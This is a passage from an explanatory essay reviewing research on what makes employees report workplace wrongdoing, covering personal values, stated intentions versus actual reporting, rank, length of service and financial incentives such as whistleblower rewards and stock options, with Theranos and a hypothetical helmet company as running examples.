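Experiments provide some evidence that values can cause reporting. The same three researchers had earlier found that prompting people to put fairness above loyalty made them more willing to report unethical behaviour in an online marketplace. This implies that the balance between the two isn't entirely fixed. A manager might shift it a little toward fairness by opening a meeting with talk of customers' safety, or toward loyalty by talking about sticking together.

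Loyalty can also encourage people to speak up. In another experiment, which Dungan and colleagues cite, reminding people of their loyalty to a group made them say they were more willing to report unethical behaviour. A loyal employee may think that stopping the fraud serves the company's real interests, as Shultz did when he tried to convince Holmes and his grandfather. The federal survey asked about fears of causing trouble and seeming disloyal, which differ somewhat from devotion to the organisation. Attachment to an employer can also change over a career, for instance after a promotion, so it may partly result from someone's position.

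Values didn't predict whether federal employees reported inside or outside their agency. Those who thought the agency fair, or said it had taught them how to report, were more likely to report inside. Whether employees go outside may therefore depend more on how an organisation treats them than on how much they care for the public. Haugen and Zhang both spent months raising concerns within Facebook before anyone outside heard them. In the hospital study, however, people higher in honesty-humility were more likely to choose to report internally (odds ratio 1.57).

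### Intentions are easier to predict than actions

Much of the research on whistleblowing asks people what they would do in a hypothetical scenario. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples of 18,781 people altogether. It found that characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were all more strongly related to intending to report than to actually reporting. Studies that use hypothetical scenarios will therefore usually overstate how well a factor predicts actual reporting.

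In the federal survey, Dungan and colleagues could compare employees' stated willingness to report wrongdoing with whether those same employees had reported it. Loyalty was the strongest predictor of willingness but was only weakly linked to actual reporting. Fear of reprisal reduced willingness but was unrelated to whether employees had reported. People who scored higher on tests of moral reasoning were more willing to blow the whistle in hypothetical cases, but less likely to do so in a 1991 field experiment.

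One likely reason is that people try to be consistent. Someone who has just told a researcher that loyalty matters to them will adjust their next answer to match, whereas a real decision depends on how good the evidence is, who the boss is and whether a colleague agrees. But this explanation doesn't account for Fischer's results, in which personality explained more of the variation in recalled actions than in intentions. The 2005 meta-analysis can't resolve this because it included age, gender and job satisfaction but no personality traits. The two studies of the six traits also differed in country, questions and type of wrongdoing, so the reversal doesn't support a strong conclusion.

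### Picking resisters from a questionnaire

In real cases, resisters scored at most about half a standard deviation higher than everyone else on any of the six traits. Suppose a company used a trait with that gap to predict who would resist, and half of the staff who saw wrongdoing would report it. Among those witnesses, 60 of every 100 who scored in the top half on the trait would be reporters, compared with 50 of every 100 chosen at random.

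The same trait is worse at predicting rarer behaviour. If 50 out of 1,000 employees would take a serious concern to a regulator, and the company picked the 100 employees with the highest scores, about ten of those 100 would go to the regulator, twice as many as in a random hundred. The other 90 would not, and the company would have missed 40 of the 50 who would. A formula that combined several traits would predict somewhat better, but it would probably work less well on new people than on those the researchers used to create it.

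Even this is optimistic, since it assumes that people answer honestly. Fischer recommends that organisations look for honesty-humility when hiring, but that trained interviewers judge it from specially designed questions, because applicants can easily fake their descriptions of themselves. That might well produce a slightly more honest workforce. But the hospital study suggests that such people would also tend to take their concerns to management first, which wouldn't help if management were running the fraud.

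Small effects can still matter across a large group. A company with thousands of employees may well get more objections overall if it hires people who care a little more about outsiders. Predicting what one person will do on one occasion is much harder. Cynthia Cooper and Stuart Johnson each let something pass and then resisted months later, though a personality test would presumably have given each of them much the same score both times.

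## Do senior employees object more or less than junior ones?

Seniority is easier for a company to observe than temperament, but researchers disagree about whether senior or junior employees object more. The famous resisters include both.

### Why rank might help or hinder

In *Principled Organizational Dissent* (1986), the management scholar Jill Graham expected senior employees to object more, because rank brings awareness, responsibility and safety. At the helmet company, the head of testing would see the results for every batch, so she would be more likely than Pat to realise that nobody had retested the failed one. She couldn't easily tell herself, as Joan did, that it was somebody else's job. She would also be harder to sack than Tomas.

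In *Hierarchical Rank and Principled Dissent* (2017), Jessica Kennedy and Cameron Anderson expected the reverse, that senior employees would object less. They argued that people of higher rank identify more strongly with the organisation, so that it is a larger part of their sense of who they are. People judge their own group kindly, so its practices look more acceptable to those who identify with it most. On their account, such an executive stays quiet because, like Pat, she sees nothing wrong, and not because she is frightened or cynical. She might object readily to something she thought was wrong.

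Both accounts could be true of the same person. The head of testing might know more than anyone else about the failed batch and have little to fear, yet regard the certificate as a reasonable commercial judgment. Kennedy's earlier dissertation, *Power and Dissent*, tried to separate the two influences, proposing that having power frees people to dissent but the process of attaining it makes them less likely to. If so, Graham could be right that a senior post makes it easier to object, but too optimistic about how willing the people who reach one are to do so.

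### Executives in the 1992 federal survey

Kennedy and Anderson first tested their prediction on 11,162 US federal employees who had answered a government survey in 1992. Executives had about 64% lower odds of having reported wrongdoing than employees of the lowest rank, if telling family and friends counted as reporting. Without those conversations, the odds were 47% lower, so part of the original gap arose because junior staff were more likely to tell family and friends.

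The remaining gap looks large, but the comparison probably included many people who had nothing to report. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Whistleblowing in the Federal Government* (1993) describes the same survey and reports that 18% of the 13,432 employees who replied said they had personally observed illegal or wasteful activity or obtained direct evidence of it in the past year. That is about 2,400 people, so most of the 11,162 in Kennedy and Anderson's analysis must have seen nothing. Those people were instructed to skip the question about reporting, and the analysis apparently counted them as not having reported.

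This matters because fewer executives may have seen wrongdoing, which alone could explain their lower odds of reporting. Suppose 1,000 people of the lowest rank and 1,000 executives answered the survey. In the table, the figures for the lowest rank match the survey's overall averages, and those for executives are invented.

| | Lowest rank | Executives |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the survey | 1,000 | 1,000 |
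| Saw wrongdoing | 180 | 80 |
| Reported it to someone who could act | 90 | 50 |
| Reporters as a share of everyone | 9% | 5% |
| Reporters as a share of those who saw wrongdoing | 50% | 63% |

In this example, executives have 47% lower odds of having reported wrongdoing, as in the real survey. But executives who saw wrongdoing were more likely to report it than junior employees who saw it. In the real survey, they might have been less likely to report it, since the 47% figure is consistent with either case.

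A gap of that size in what people say they saw is plausible. Between 1992 and 2010, the share of federal employees who said they had seen wrongdoing fell from 17.7% to 11.1%, according to the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board. Executives also had reason to view the most common kind of wrongdoing differently. In 1992, 35% of observers said the most serious problem they had seen was waste caused by a badly managed programme, and 70% of those people placed it outside their own work group. The Board warned that outsiders may not know why managers made a decision. Two respondents gave affirmative action as their example of waste, a view that the officials running those programmes presumably didn't share.

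An executive is unlikely to describe her own programme as badly managed. She may understand it better than its critics do, or she may be too attached to it to see the problem. Only the second explanation supports Kennedy and Anderson's theory, and the survey can't show which is right.

Kennedy and Anderson concede that senior employees may fix problems themselves or see different problems from those junior employees see. The questionnaire listed people and bodies that an employee might have told, from a family member to Congress, but had no option for employees who had stopped the activity themselves. An executive who cancelled a wasteful contract on her own authority might well have ticked "I did not report the activity".

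Reporting rates also varied widely with the type of wrongdoing. Of those who saw bribery, or someone tolerating a danger to public health or safety, 78% reported it, compared with 35% of those who saw somebody using an official position for personal benefit. If executives more often encounter abuses of position and junior staff more often encounter safety hazards, executives will report less even if they are equally willing.

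### Why reviews reach the opposite conclusion

Reviews of whistleblowing research tend to favour Graham. In *Making Sense of Whistle-Blowing's Antecedents* (2009), Vadera, Aguilera and Caza examined how whistleblowers differ from people who saw wrongdoing and didn't report it. They found mixed results for age and gender but fairly consistent ones for position in the organisation. Whistleblowers tended to be in higher-level or supervisory jobs, with more education and better pay. Miceli and Near, for example, found this pattern in a 1980 federal survey.

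Vadera and colleagues also cite five studies that found no link between whistleblowing and characteristics such as performance, education or position. Overall, the evidence suggests that senior staff are somewhat more likely to blow the whistle, at least among people who recognise wrongdoing they have seen.

That condition largely explains how the reviews and the 1992 analysis can both be right. Executives may report wrongdoing more often when they see it, yet report less often overall because they see less of it. But the reviews leave out everyone who reports seeing no wrongdoing, including people like Pat. If promotion leads executives to regard a fraud as normal business, the reviews exclude the people Kennedy and Anderson are worried about.

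The two sets of findings may also concern different levels of seniority. Many of the senior whistleblowers in the reviews were supervisors, only a step or two above their staff. Kennedy and Anderson found the largest difference between the lowest rank and executives. Reporting could rise with the first promotion or two and fall near the top, where people have often approved the practices being reported.

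Another possible reason is that reporting is part of a supervisor's job. Vadera and colleagues found consistent evidence that people who see reporting as part of their role are more likely to do it. Senior staff may therefore report more without being braver. Excluding reports made as part of normal duties, as Brown's team did in Australia, would probably weaken the link the reviews found between rank and reporting.

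### Giving people a rank at random

Kennedy and Anderson avoided most of these problems in two experiments. They randomly assigned participants a higher or lower rank within a group, confronted them with a lie by the group, and measured who objected. People with higher rank objected less. They also identified more with the group and judged its conduct more ethical, as the theory predicts.

Everybody faced the same kind of lie, so the high-ranking participants can't have objected less because they had seen fewer problems. Random assignment also rules out the explanation that organisations promote people who don't make trouble. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the survey that rank itself can discourage dissent.

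The experimental results are slightly odd given Kennedy's earlier proposal that the long climb to the top matters. Nobody in the laboratory had spent fifteen years earning a promotion, and holding a title for a single session was apparently enough to produce the effect. Either the climb matters less than she first thought, or it would add to the effect found in the laboratory.

However, the experiments removed most of the advantages Graham had in mind. Rank couldn't make people more aware of the lie, because the researchers showed it to everyone, and it couldn't protect them from dismissal, because nobody had a job to lose. A senior title in a short experiment also carries little of the responsibility that Adam Rosendorff had as laboratory director at Theranos, where the results went out under his licence. The experiments show that rank can make people more tolerant of their group's dishonesty,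 but not whether that tolerance outweighs what a senior person in a real company knows and is responsible for.

### Committed members who object

Dominic Packer, who identified the importance of the 150-volt point in Milgram's experiments, argues instead that members who identify strongly with a group dissent because they think it is harming itself. He set out this normative conflict model in *On Being Both With Us and Against Us* (2008). Members who care little about the group have less reason to start an argument that will make them unpopular, and may just leave.

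Theranos had people who fit the view that commitment silences employees and people who fit the view that it makes them speak, so neither view holds for everyone. George Shultz believed in the company so firmly that he trusted Elizabeth Holmes over his grandson. Surekha Gangakhedkar had as much reason as anyone to want the machine to succeed, but she told Holmes that it wasn't ready for patients.

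The two theories mostly concern different stages of the decision. Kennedy and Anderson explain why a committed person might not notice that a practice is wrong, while Packer explains what such a person does after concluding that it is harmful. Identification could therefore make executives less likely to recognise a problem but more determined to stop it if they do.

The type of wrongdoing would then matter too. A group usually lies because it expects to gain, so a committed member who considers only the group's interests has little reason to object to a successful lie. The same member might object strongly to a practice likely to bankrupt the company, such as shipping helmets that crack. The lie in Kennedy and Anderson's experiments may therefore have been a poor test of Packer's theory. A senior employee's reaction might depend on whether she expects the company to get away with the wrongdoing.

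Surveys of commitment give both theories some support. According to Vadera and colleagues, Brewer and Seiden (1998) analysed the 1992 federal survey and found that whistleblowers reported high job commitment and satisfaction. Kennedy and Anderson used the same survey to argue that attachment keeps people quiet. Brewer and Seiden's result is some evidence against the view that attached employees generally stay silent, although job commitment isn't quite the same as identification and the whistleblowers answered after the event.

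In another study that Vadera and colleagues cite, Somers and Casal (1994) surveyed 613 management accountants. Those moderately committed to their employer were more willing to report wrongdoing than either the least or the most committed. This could mean that people need to care enough about an organisation to bother correcting it, but not so much that they excuse everything it does. However, the accountants were only stating their intentions, which are often a poor guide to behaviour.

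Part of the confusion is that reporting a fraud can look loyal or disloyal, depending on who is told. Telling the chief executive gives the company a chance to fix the problem before the public finds out, while telling a newspaper may damage the company badly. A senior employee who identifies with the company might therefore be willing to report internally but not externally. Most of these studies use overall reporting rates, which would hide that difference. Personal loyalty to colleagues is a separate influence, and it was only weakly linked to reporting among federal employees.

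### Reporting someone of a different rank

Rank also affects how close an employee is to the wrongdoer. Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis (2022), in *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing*, pooled 22 experiments with 4,316 participants. Each experiment compared people's willingness to report a wrongdoer close to them with their willingness to report a more distant one. Overall, the experiments showed no clear effect of closeness.

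That overall result hid two opposite effects. People were 0.46 standard deviations less willing to report someone they felt personally close to, such as a friend. They were 0.34 standard deviations more willing to report someone near their own rank than someone further from it. Neither effect is huge. If one person considered reporting a wrongdoer of similar rank and another considered reporting one of distant rank, the first would be more willing in about 60 of 100 such pairs.

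At work, people tend to make friends with colleagues at their own level, so the employees with the least reason to be intimidated by a wrongdoer are often those who like him most. If the wrongdoer is the chief executive, a laboratory technician may find him too powerful to report. The finance director may be less intimidated, but may also have become his friend over years of working together.

In a 1992 survey by the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, federal employees similarly said they were more willing to report a peer than a boss, and most willing to report an outsider. Of all respondents, 69% said they would be at least somewhat likely to blow the whistle on their immediate supervisor, compared with 76% for a co-worker in their own group, 84% for a federal employee outside it, and 92% for a contractor or vendor. Only half of the respondents who had seen wrongdoing had actually told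 someone who could act.

Batolas and colleagues studied the distance between the observer and the wrongdoer, but didn't test whether senior people are more willing to report in general. All 22 experiments measured intentions to report rather than actual reporting. Their results suggest that the answer depends on the wrongdoer's rank. Senior staff should find it easier than junior staff to report a middle manager, but when a fraud is directed from the top, there may be nobody who is both equal in rank to the wrongdoer and personally distant from him.

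### How colleagues and employers treat senior objectors

Graham's argument about safety has some experimental support as it applies to colleagues. In *When are Do-Gooders Treated Badly* (2016), Wellman, Mayer and colleagues argued that people expect those with formal authority to take a stand and juniors to follow instructions. A junior employee who objects therefore breaks two expectations, by disrupting the work and by stepping outside her role.

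Three types of study compared reactions to objectors with and without formal power. In the first, working people recalled going along with a colleague's questionable behaviour and described another colleague who either had or hadn't objected. In the second, online participants reacted to someone who refused to complete a biased hiring task. In the third, laboratory participants worked in a virtual team with a member who refused to finish a project because of concerns about child labour. Across the studies, people thought objectors with formal power were warmer than those without it, and were less inclined to insult, pressure or snub them.

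The people judging the objectors had often gone along with the practice themselves. This makes the finding more useful because, if the disputed research on moral rebels is right, these are the colleagues most likely to resent an objector. But the studies measured colleagues' reactions, and a chief executive can still fire an objector whose colleagues are friendly.

*Whistleblowing*, by Public Concern at Work and the University of Greenwich, analyzed 1,000 cases from a British charity's confidential advice line in 2009 and 2010. Employers tended to ignore junior staff who raised concerns and to dismiss senior staff sooner. In most cases, the caller described no response from management. When managers did respond to a first complaint, 33% of those callers experienced a formal reprisal such as demotion or suspension, and 24% lost their jobs.

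The researchers suggest that employers see a powerful objector as a bigger threat. Someone near the top has few people left to approach inside the organisation, so managers may expect her to go outside next. She may also be at greater risk because she has nobody to tell except higher management. Callers who first raised a concern with higher management were more likely to lose their jobs than those who began with their line manager. A junior employee who skipped several layers of management might therefore face much the same risk.

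These cases can't show how dangerous it usually is for senior people to object, because an executive whose objection quickly stops the practice has no reason to call an advice line. Executives probably get that result more often than clerks. The analysis does show that a senior post can make someone a target, which weakens the assumption that rank brings safety.

Being ignored is discouraging, but it can give a junior employee time to gather evidence. After Cheung first reported the failed controls at Theranos, she stayed for another five months and kept detailed records. A senior employee who is dismissed loses that chance but may already have seen enough to be convincing. Rosendorff was an exception to the British pattern, because he complained to Holmes and Balwani for more than a year and eventually resigned.

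His resignation fits research by Public Concern at Work and the University of Greenwich, which found that executives were much more likely than other staff to resign after raising a concern. Executives who stayed saw their position worsen until the employer silenced them or they moved on. The researchers think executives may feel obliged to leave because their concerns often challenge the organisation's leadership.

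The 1992 federal survey missed anyone who had objected and left, which could also distort its comparison of senior and junior employees. If federal executives resigned as readily as the British ones, Kennedy and Anderson's figures make senior people look somewhat more compliant than they were.

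## Are newcomers more likely to speak up than long-serving staff?

Senior employees have usually served longer, so some of the apparent effect of rank may be an effect of time in the job. But rank and length of service don't always go together. Adam Rosendorff joined Theranos as its laboratory director, and many people spend twenty years at a company without managing anyone.

### What newcomers notice and what they lack

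Suppose the helmet company hires a new tester, Mei, who finds in her second week that the failed batch has a passing certificate. The mismatch looks odd to her because she has just read the test manual. Frank, who has worked there for twelve years, has seen it so often that he no longer notices it. Mei also has few friendships at work to lose, and she has never signed such a certificate. Frank has signed four, so if he reports this one, somebody will ask about the others.

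Public Concern at Work and the University of Greenwich call Frank's problem "guilt by association" and say it can silence long-serving staff who have known about wrongdoing for some time. But the most common reason people gave Public Concern at Work's advisers for keeping quiet was that they expected nothing to be done. Long-serving staff like Frank may expect this because they remember what happened to the last complaint.

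Mei has her own reasons to hesitate. For all she knows, the company retests failed batches every Friday, and she would look foolish for raising the failures. The only person she knows to tell is the quality manager, who signed the certificate. She also has little credibility. Vadera and colleagues cite a 1958 theory that people earn credit with a group by conforming to its norms and helping it succeed, and can later draw on that credit to act differently. Frank has far more of this credit than Mei, but he earned some of it by going along with things, perhaps including the certificates. As a newcomer at Theranos, where she worked for a few months, Erika Cheung saw the failed controls clearly but doubted that she had understood them.

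People may find it easier to speak up when they don't know what will happen. *Whistleblowing as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2017) discusses interviews that Rothschild and Miethe held with more than 200 American whistleblowers. Many had become whistleblowers almost by accident. They told their line manager and then a senior manager, each time believing that the manager would fix the problem, and they almost never foresaw the consequences. Someone who has seen an earlier complaint ignored is less likely to be so hopeful. Newcomers may therefore speak up more readily because they are more optimistic, without being any braver, and they may lose that optimism after the first rebuff.

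### How often newcomers rang the advice line

Advisers at the British charity Public Concern at Work recorded length of service for 717 of the 1,000 callers. Of these, 277 (39%) had been with their employer for less than two years. The charity and the University of Greenwich conclude that new staff are more willing to speak up, but at one point they wrongly call this 39% the majority.

The 39% means little without knowing how many workers are new. If 39% of all employees had under two years' service, newcomers would be ringing exactly as often as everybody else. Let *b* be the share of all employees with under two years' service. Then newcomers' rate of calling, relative to everyone else's, is:

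(0.39 / *b*) ÷ (0.61 / (1 − *b*))

The first bracket compares newcomers' share of the callers with their share of the workforce, and the second does the same for longer-serving staff. If newcomers make up 25% of the workforce (*b*), they called about 1.9 times as often as longer-serving staff. The ratio falls to 1.5 if *b* is 30%, and to 1 if it is 39%.

The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills, then responsible for employment law, reported in *Historical labour market statistics* that 26.9% of people in work had under two years' service in 2009 and 24.8% did in 2010. These shares give relative rates of about 1.7 for 2009 and 1.9 for 2010. The calls ran from August 2009 to December 2010, so the 2010 rate fits more of the period.

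| Length of service | Callers | Workforce, 2009 | Workforce, 2010 | Callers' share divided by workforce share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 years | 277 (39%) | 26.9% | 24.8% | 1.4 to 1.6 |
| 2 to 5 years | 235 (33%) | 22.8% | 23.7% | 1.4 |
| 5 to 10 years | 87 (12%) | 19.6% | 19.3% | 0.6 |
| Over 10 years | 118 (16%) | 30.8% | 32.3% | 0.5 |

Relative to their numbers, people with two to five years' service called almost as often as people with under two, and the rate dropped after five years. A newcomer's fresh perspective can hardly explain this, because people in their fourth year are no longer new. The pattern fits better with something that builds up slowly, such as friendships, a pension, or a growing belief that complaints achieve nothing.

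Some people in the second group may have been newer when they first objected, because the researchers counted service up to the day of the call and most callers had already raised the matter at least once. However, about half of the cases of known duration had lasted less than six months, so this probably moved only a few people into the next group.

The 283 callers whose length of service is unknown could also distort the comparison. If all of them had served for more than two years, which is very unlikely, newcomers would make up 28% of all callers and their relative rate would fall to between 1.0 and 1.2.

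The workforce figures are also flawed because they include the self-employed, who have no employer to report. The share of newcomers among employees alone may have been higher. The UK government's *Unfair dismissal* puts it at 31% in 2023, and if it was the same in 2010, the relative rate would be 1.4.

### Why newcomers might need advice more

Everyone in these figures had asked for advice, which isn't the same as speaking up. Mei would ring the advice line because she doesn't know whom to tell, but Frank does know, so he may never need to ring. Newcomers would then ring more often even if both groups objected equally often.

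The law gave newcomers another reason to call. At the time, employees needed a year's service to bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, but whistleblower protection applied from their first day. Someone sacked after eight months would want to know whether an earlier complaint counted as whistleblowing. Public Concern at Work and the University of Greenwich reject the suspicion that such people misuse the law, pointing out that the most common concerns were matters of public interest. That's a fair reply to the charge of misuse, but a nurse with a genuine worry about patients might still have called only because she had no other legal protection.

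Newer staff also seem to end up in more disputes of every kind. BIS's *Resolving Workplace Disputes* (2011) reports that, among people with at least a year's service, those in their second year made up about 12% of employees but 14% of unfair dismissal claimants, a relative rate of roughly 1.2. The survey of claimants was small, and BIS suggests that employers may dismiss newer staff more often. Even so, some of the newcomers who rang the charity may have been in trouble with their employer for reasons unrelated to how readily they object.

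The callers' occupations also affect the comparison. Health and care workers made up 29% of callers but only 13% of workers in England and Wales, and the TUC, the federation of British trade unions, lists care among the jobs where short service is common. If newcomers made up a third of workers in the callers' occupations, instead of a quarter, their relative rate of calling would fall from 1.9 to 1.3.

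Together these explanations could plausibly account for most of the gap. The calls are still some evidence, though weak, that newer staff speak up more, because 868 of the 1,000 callers had already raised their concern with somebody.

### Reporting rates in staff surveys

Surveys of whole workforces include people who never call an advice line, and they show a much smaller gap between newcomers and long-serving staff. In Kennedy and Anderson's analysis of the 1992 US federal survey, length of service had no detectable relation to reporting wrongdoing (z = 0.02). A z-score divides an estimated effect by its margin of uncertainty, and researchers usually look for a value of about 2 before they take an effect seriously.

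As with the figures on executives, though, most of the people in this analysis had probably seen no wrongdoing. Someone hired four months before the survey had less time to see any. If newcomers saw less wrongdoing but reported more of what they saw, the two effects could cancel out. A single estimate for length of service could also miss a pattern in which reporting rises with length of service and then falls.

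Studies limited to people who had seen wrongdoing don't settle whether newcomers are more likely to report it. In 1988, Miceli and Near analysed an earlier federal survey and found that observers were more likely to report internally if they had served longer or felt more positive about their work. Vadera and colleagues class length of service among the factors with inconsistent results. They conclude that longer service tends to go with internal reporting and shorter service with external reporting, but they also list five studies that found no significant link.

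The evidence that newcomers are more likely than long-serving staff to report wrongdoing outside the organisation is thin. They might do so because they know fewer of the internal channels, feel less attached to the organisation, and have less invested in saving it from embarrassment. The evidence includes a study by Dworkin and Baucus of legal cases in which employers had fired the whistleblower. Such cases leave out anyone who went to a regulator and kept their job, so they may under-represent long-serving staff if those staff are better at keeping their jobs.

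The link between long service and internal reporting, like the link with rank, may partly reflect duties that come with promotion. Brown and his team allowed for this by separating managers who reported only people below them. Outside reports are so rare that even if newcomers were twice as likely to make them, the extra reports would add little to the total, though they might add many to the number that regulators receive.

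### New, young, junior or about to leave

Many newcomers are also young. In official data from late 2009 to autumn 2010, people under 30 were 24% of the workforce but 44% of those in their second year with an employer, according to agediscrimination.info's *Age discrimination and increasing the unfair dismissal qualifying period to two years*. Cheung and Tyler Shultz were both new graduates, so their example can't show whether youth or newness mattered more.

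Youth alone probably can't explain the advice-line figures. If half of all newcomers were under 30, about 16% of longer-serving staff would be under 30. People under 30 would then have to ring more than five times as often as older people for age alone to produce a relative rate of 1.9. If they rang twice as often, the relative rate would be only 1.3.

Research on age is as mixed as research on length of service. In the 1992 federal survey, older staff reported less, even though length of service made no difference, so youth may matter more than newness. But older staff may have reported less because they saw less that they considered wrong. Among the studies that Vadera and colleagues review, one from China found that older employees were less likely to report internally, several found no link, and Goldman (2001) found that older workers were more likely to file discrimination claims. Those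 claims are partly about a person's own treatment, and older workers may face more discrimination.

Stansbury and Victor (2009) found that employees who were young and new felt less informal pressure from those around them to behave well, and that people who felt more of this pressure were more likely to blow the whistle. That would make newcomers less likely to report wrongdoing in a decent organisation. In a corrupt one, where colleagues expect silence, it could make them more likely to report, because they haven't yet learned to care what those colleagues think.

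The effect of being new is harder to separate from the effect of low rank because researchers disagree about how rank affects reporting. Most reviews suggest that senior staff report more. If so, newcomers' junior jobs would hide part of any tendency they have to speak up. Kennedy and Anderson argue that rank makes people more tolerant of their group's conduct, in which case some of the apparent effect of being new would come from holding a junior post.

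People who don't expect to stay long also have less to lose. Figures on care workers who contacted the advice line give this idea only weak support. Among people who described what happened after a third attempt to raise their concern, 42% of care workers had resigned, compared with 15% across the six most common industries. The charity suggests that care workers can move between jobs easily. But those percentages come from just 58 people in total, and after a first attempt care workers were slightly less likely than others to resign.

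Departures can also make newcomers look bolder than long-serving staff, even if nobody has become more timid. Suppose the helmet company hires 100 people, 20 of whom would object to a false certificate. Five years later, 40 of the other 80 are still there, but only four of the 20 are, because the rest objected and then quit or lost their jobs. The share who would object has fallen from 20% to 9%. Shultz described something similar at Theranos. If this is the main reason for the drop after five years, moving Frank to a new department wouldn't make him more likely to speak.

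Long-serving employees who speak up may be reacting to something new. Among callers whose length of service was known, 29% had been with their employer for more than five years, but only about 15% of the wrongdoing whose duration was known had lasted more than two. Unless the missing records are very different, at least half of the long-serving callers must have been worried about something that began, or that they first noticed, well after they joined, so they had not kept quiet about it for years. Similarly, Surekha Gangakhedkar had worked at Theranos for years but had only just learned of the plan to test patients.

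## Do money, family and professional ties outside the company make refusal easier?

Two employees hired at the same rank in the same week can have very different lives outside work. Tomas, at the helmet company, knew about the regulator's hotline but couldn't face six months without pay. Savings or a well-paid wife would have made it easier to call. Good prospects of another job would have let him leave. Belonging to a profession could have given him a standard other than his manager's for judging the certificate, and perhaps a licence he could lose if he ignored that standard. Ravi, who couldn't think whom to tell, mainly lacked a contact such as a lawyer, a regulator or a journalist.

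One person often has several of these advantages. A senior doctor may well have savings, a licence, a choice of hospitals and a lawyer, so if doctors object more often, it's hard to know which one explains it. The best studies avoid this problem by looking at a change that affected mainly one of them, such as a cut in unemployment benefit. These studies provide much more evidence about money than about professions or contacts.

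### Employees who exposed large frauds

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. The researchers read about 800 news articles on each case to identify who first exposed it. The company's own management or board did so in 64 cases. Of the other 152, employees exposed 26 (17%), more than any other group, while auditors exposed 16 and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ten. The figure for employees may be too low because it excludes anyone who secretly tipped off a reporter.

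Roughly four in ten of these whistleblowers hid their identity. Of the 17 whose names became known, 14 said that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Many also moved to another industry, and often to another town. They had decided that speaking up was worth it, so the colleagues who kept quiet may have expected even worse.

A few whistleblowers received large rewards. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company for defrauding the US government and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Three such suits in Dyck and colleagues' sample had paid whistleblowers $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds revealed by someone other than management, compared with 14% in other industries. The researchers conclude that the prospect of a reward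 encourages people to come forward.

That comparison rests on few cases. The percentages imply that employees exposed about seven of 17 frauds in healthcare and 19 of 135 elsewhere, so four fewer whistleblowers would have cut the healthcare figure to 18%. The researchers tested some rival explanations. Employees in regulated industries generally weren't more likely to expose fraud, and the gap remained after accounting for the number of management layers in each industry. But unlike banks and power companies, hospitals employ many doctors and nurses with duties to patients, so some of the apparent effect of money could be an effect of profession.

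*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021), a later study, better isolates the effect of rewards. It uses more than 5,000 False Claims Act suits from 1994 to 2012. In that period, three appeal court decisions raised what whistleblowers could expect to win, but only in the districts those courts covered. Whistleblowers there then filed 6.9% more suits than they otherwise would have. The government investigated suits from those districts for longer, and more of them ended in a settlement, so the extra suits don't seem to have been mostly frivolous.

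A rise of 6.9% is much smaller than the healthcare gap. The two results may be compatible, because these decisions only improved an existing reward, whereas most staff outside healthcare could expect no reward at all. It's also possible that the 2009 study overstates the effect of money.

Whistleblowers' rewards can exceed their average estimated loss of income. Dey and colleagues compared whistleblowers with people of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company. One, five and ten years after filing, whistleblowers' estimated incomes were $5,500 to $6,500 a year lower, or about 7% to 9%. The expected reward was around $140,000, enough to cover more than 20 years of such losses. But the researchers estimated each person's income from the median for their neighbourhood, so the figures would not show a loss for someone whose salary halved but who kept her house.

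The money also arrives late, if it arrives at all. Some of the large payouts in the earlier study took five or ten years. Tomas's mortgage payments would come due long before then, so a reward is most useful to someone who already has savings to live on.

### Savings tied up in the company's shares

Some employees have plenty of money that depends entirely on their employer. A stock option is the right to buy a company's shares at a fixed price, so it gains value as the share price rises and can become worthless if the price falls. People usually commit accounting fraud to keep the share price up. An employee with many options can therefore gain while the fraud continues and lose heavily when somebody exposes it.

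In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) asked whether companies grant ordinary staff stock options to keep them quiet about misreporting. They studied 784 shareholder lawsuits over alleged misreporting at 663 US companies between 1996 and 2011. The averages below, quoted from Posner's (2016) summary of the study, show how many options companies granted to ordinary staff.

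| Companies | Options granted, as a share of all company shares |
|---|---|
| Control companies, with no alleged misreporting | 1.62% |
| Misreporting companies, before it began | 2.17% |
| Misreporting companies, while it continued | 2.49% |
| Misreporting companies, after it became public | 1.67% |
| Misreporting companies where an employee blew the whistle | 1.37% |
| Misreporting companies where no employee did | 2.44% |

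The last two rows are both below the overall average of 2.49%, so they must come from a slightly different set of companies or years. Still, companies without a whistleblower granted 78% more options than those with one, and their staff already held options over 6.14% of the shares, compared with 3.47% at companies with a whistleblower.

It is unclear whether the options caused the silence. The misreporting companies already granted more options than the control companies before the misreporting began, and that earlier difference accounts for nearly two-thirds of the later gap. Companies can have ordinary reasons to grant options, such as wanting to pay staff without spending cash or having a soaring share price. Company size could also explain some of the difference in whistleblowing, because a huge, mature company may grant options over a smaller share of its stock and also has more employees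 who might report wrongdoing.

Call and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is circumstantial, because they couldn't observe why employees spoke or stayed quiet. A published response, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, also describes the evidence as circumstantial, and as "puzzling in several respects".

*Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) makes it more plausible that stock options influence ordinary staff. Holderness and colleagues found that companies manipulated their reported profits more when these staff received more options, though less so under close monitoring. In their tests, neither a shortage of cash nor an overvalued share price explained the link. However, they studied manipulation, not whistleblowing.

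Owning shares could also encourage employees to speak up. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* points out that owners benefit in the long run if somebody stops a fraud before it grows. That reasoning should apply best to an employee who has to hold her shares for years, and hardly at all to one who can sell next month. Options may also affect what people notice. Pat assumed that somebody had retested the helmets, and he would have found that even easier to believe if his house deposit had depended on it. This may matter wherever staff hold much of their wealth in their employer's shares, as some do at AI companies.

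### When losing a job costs less

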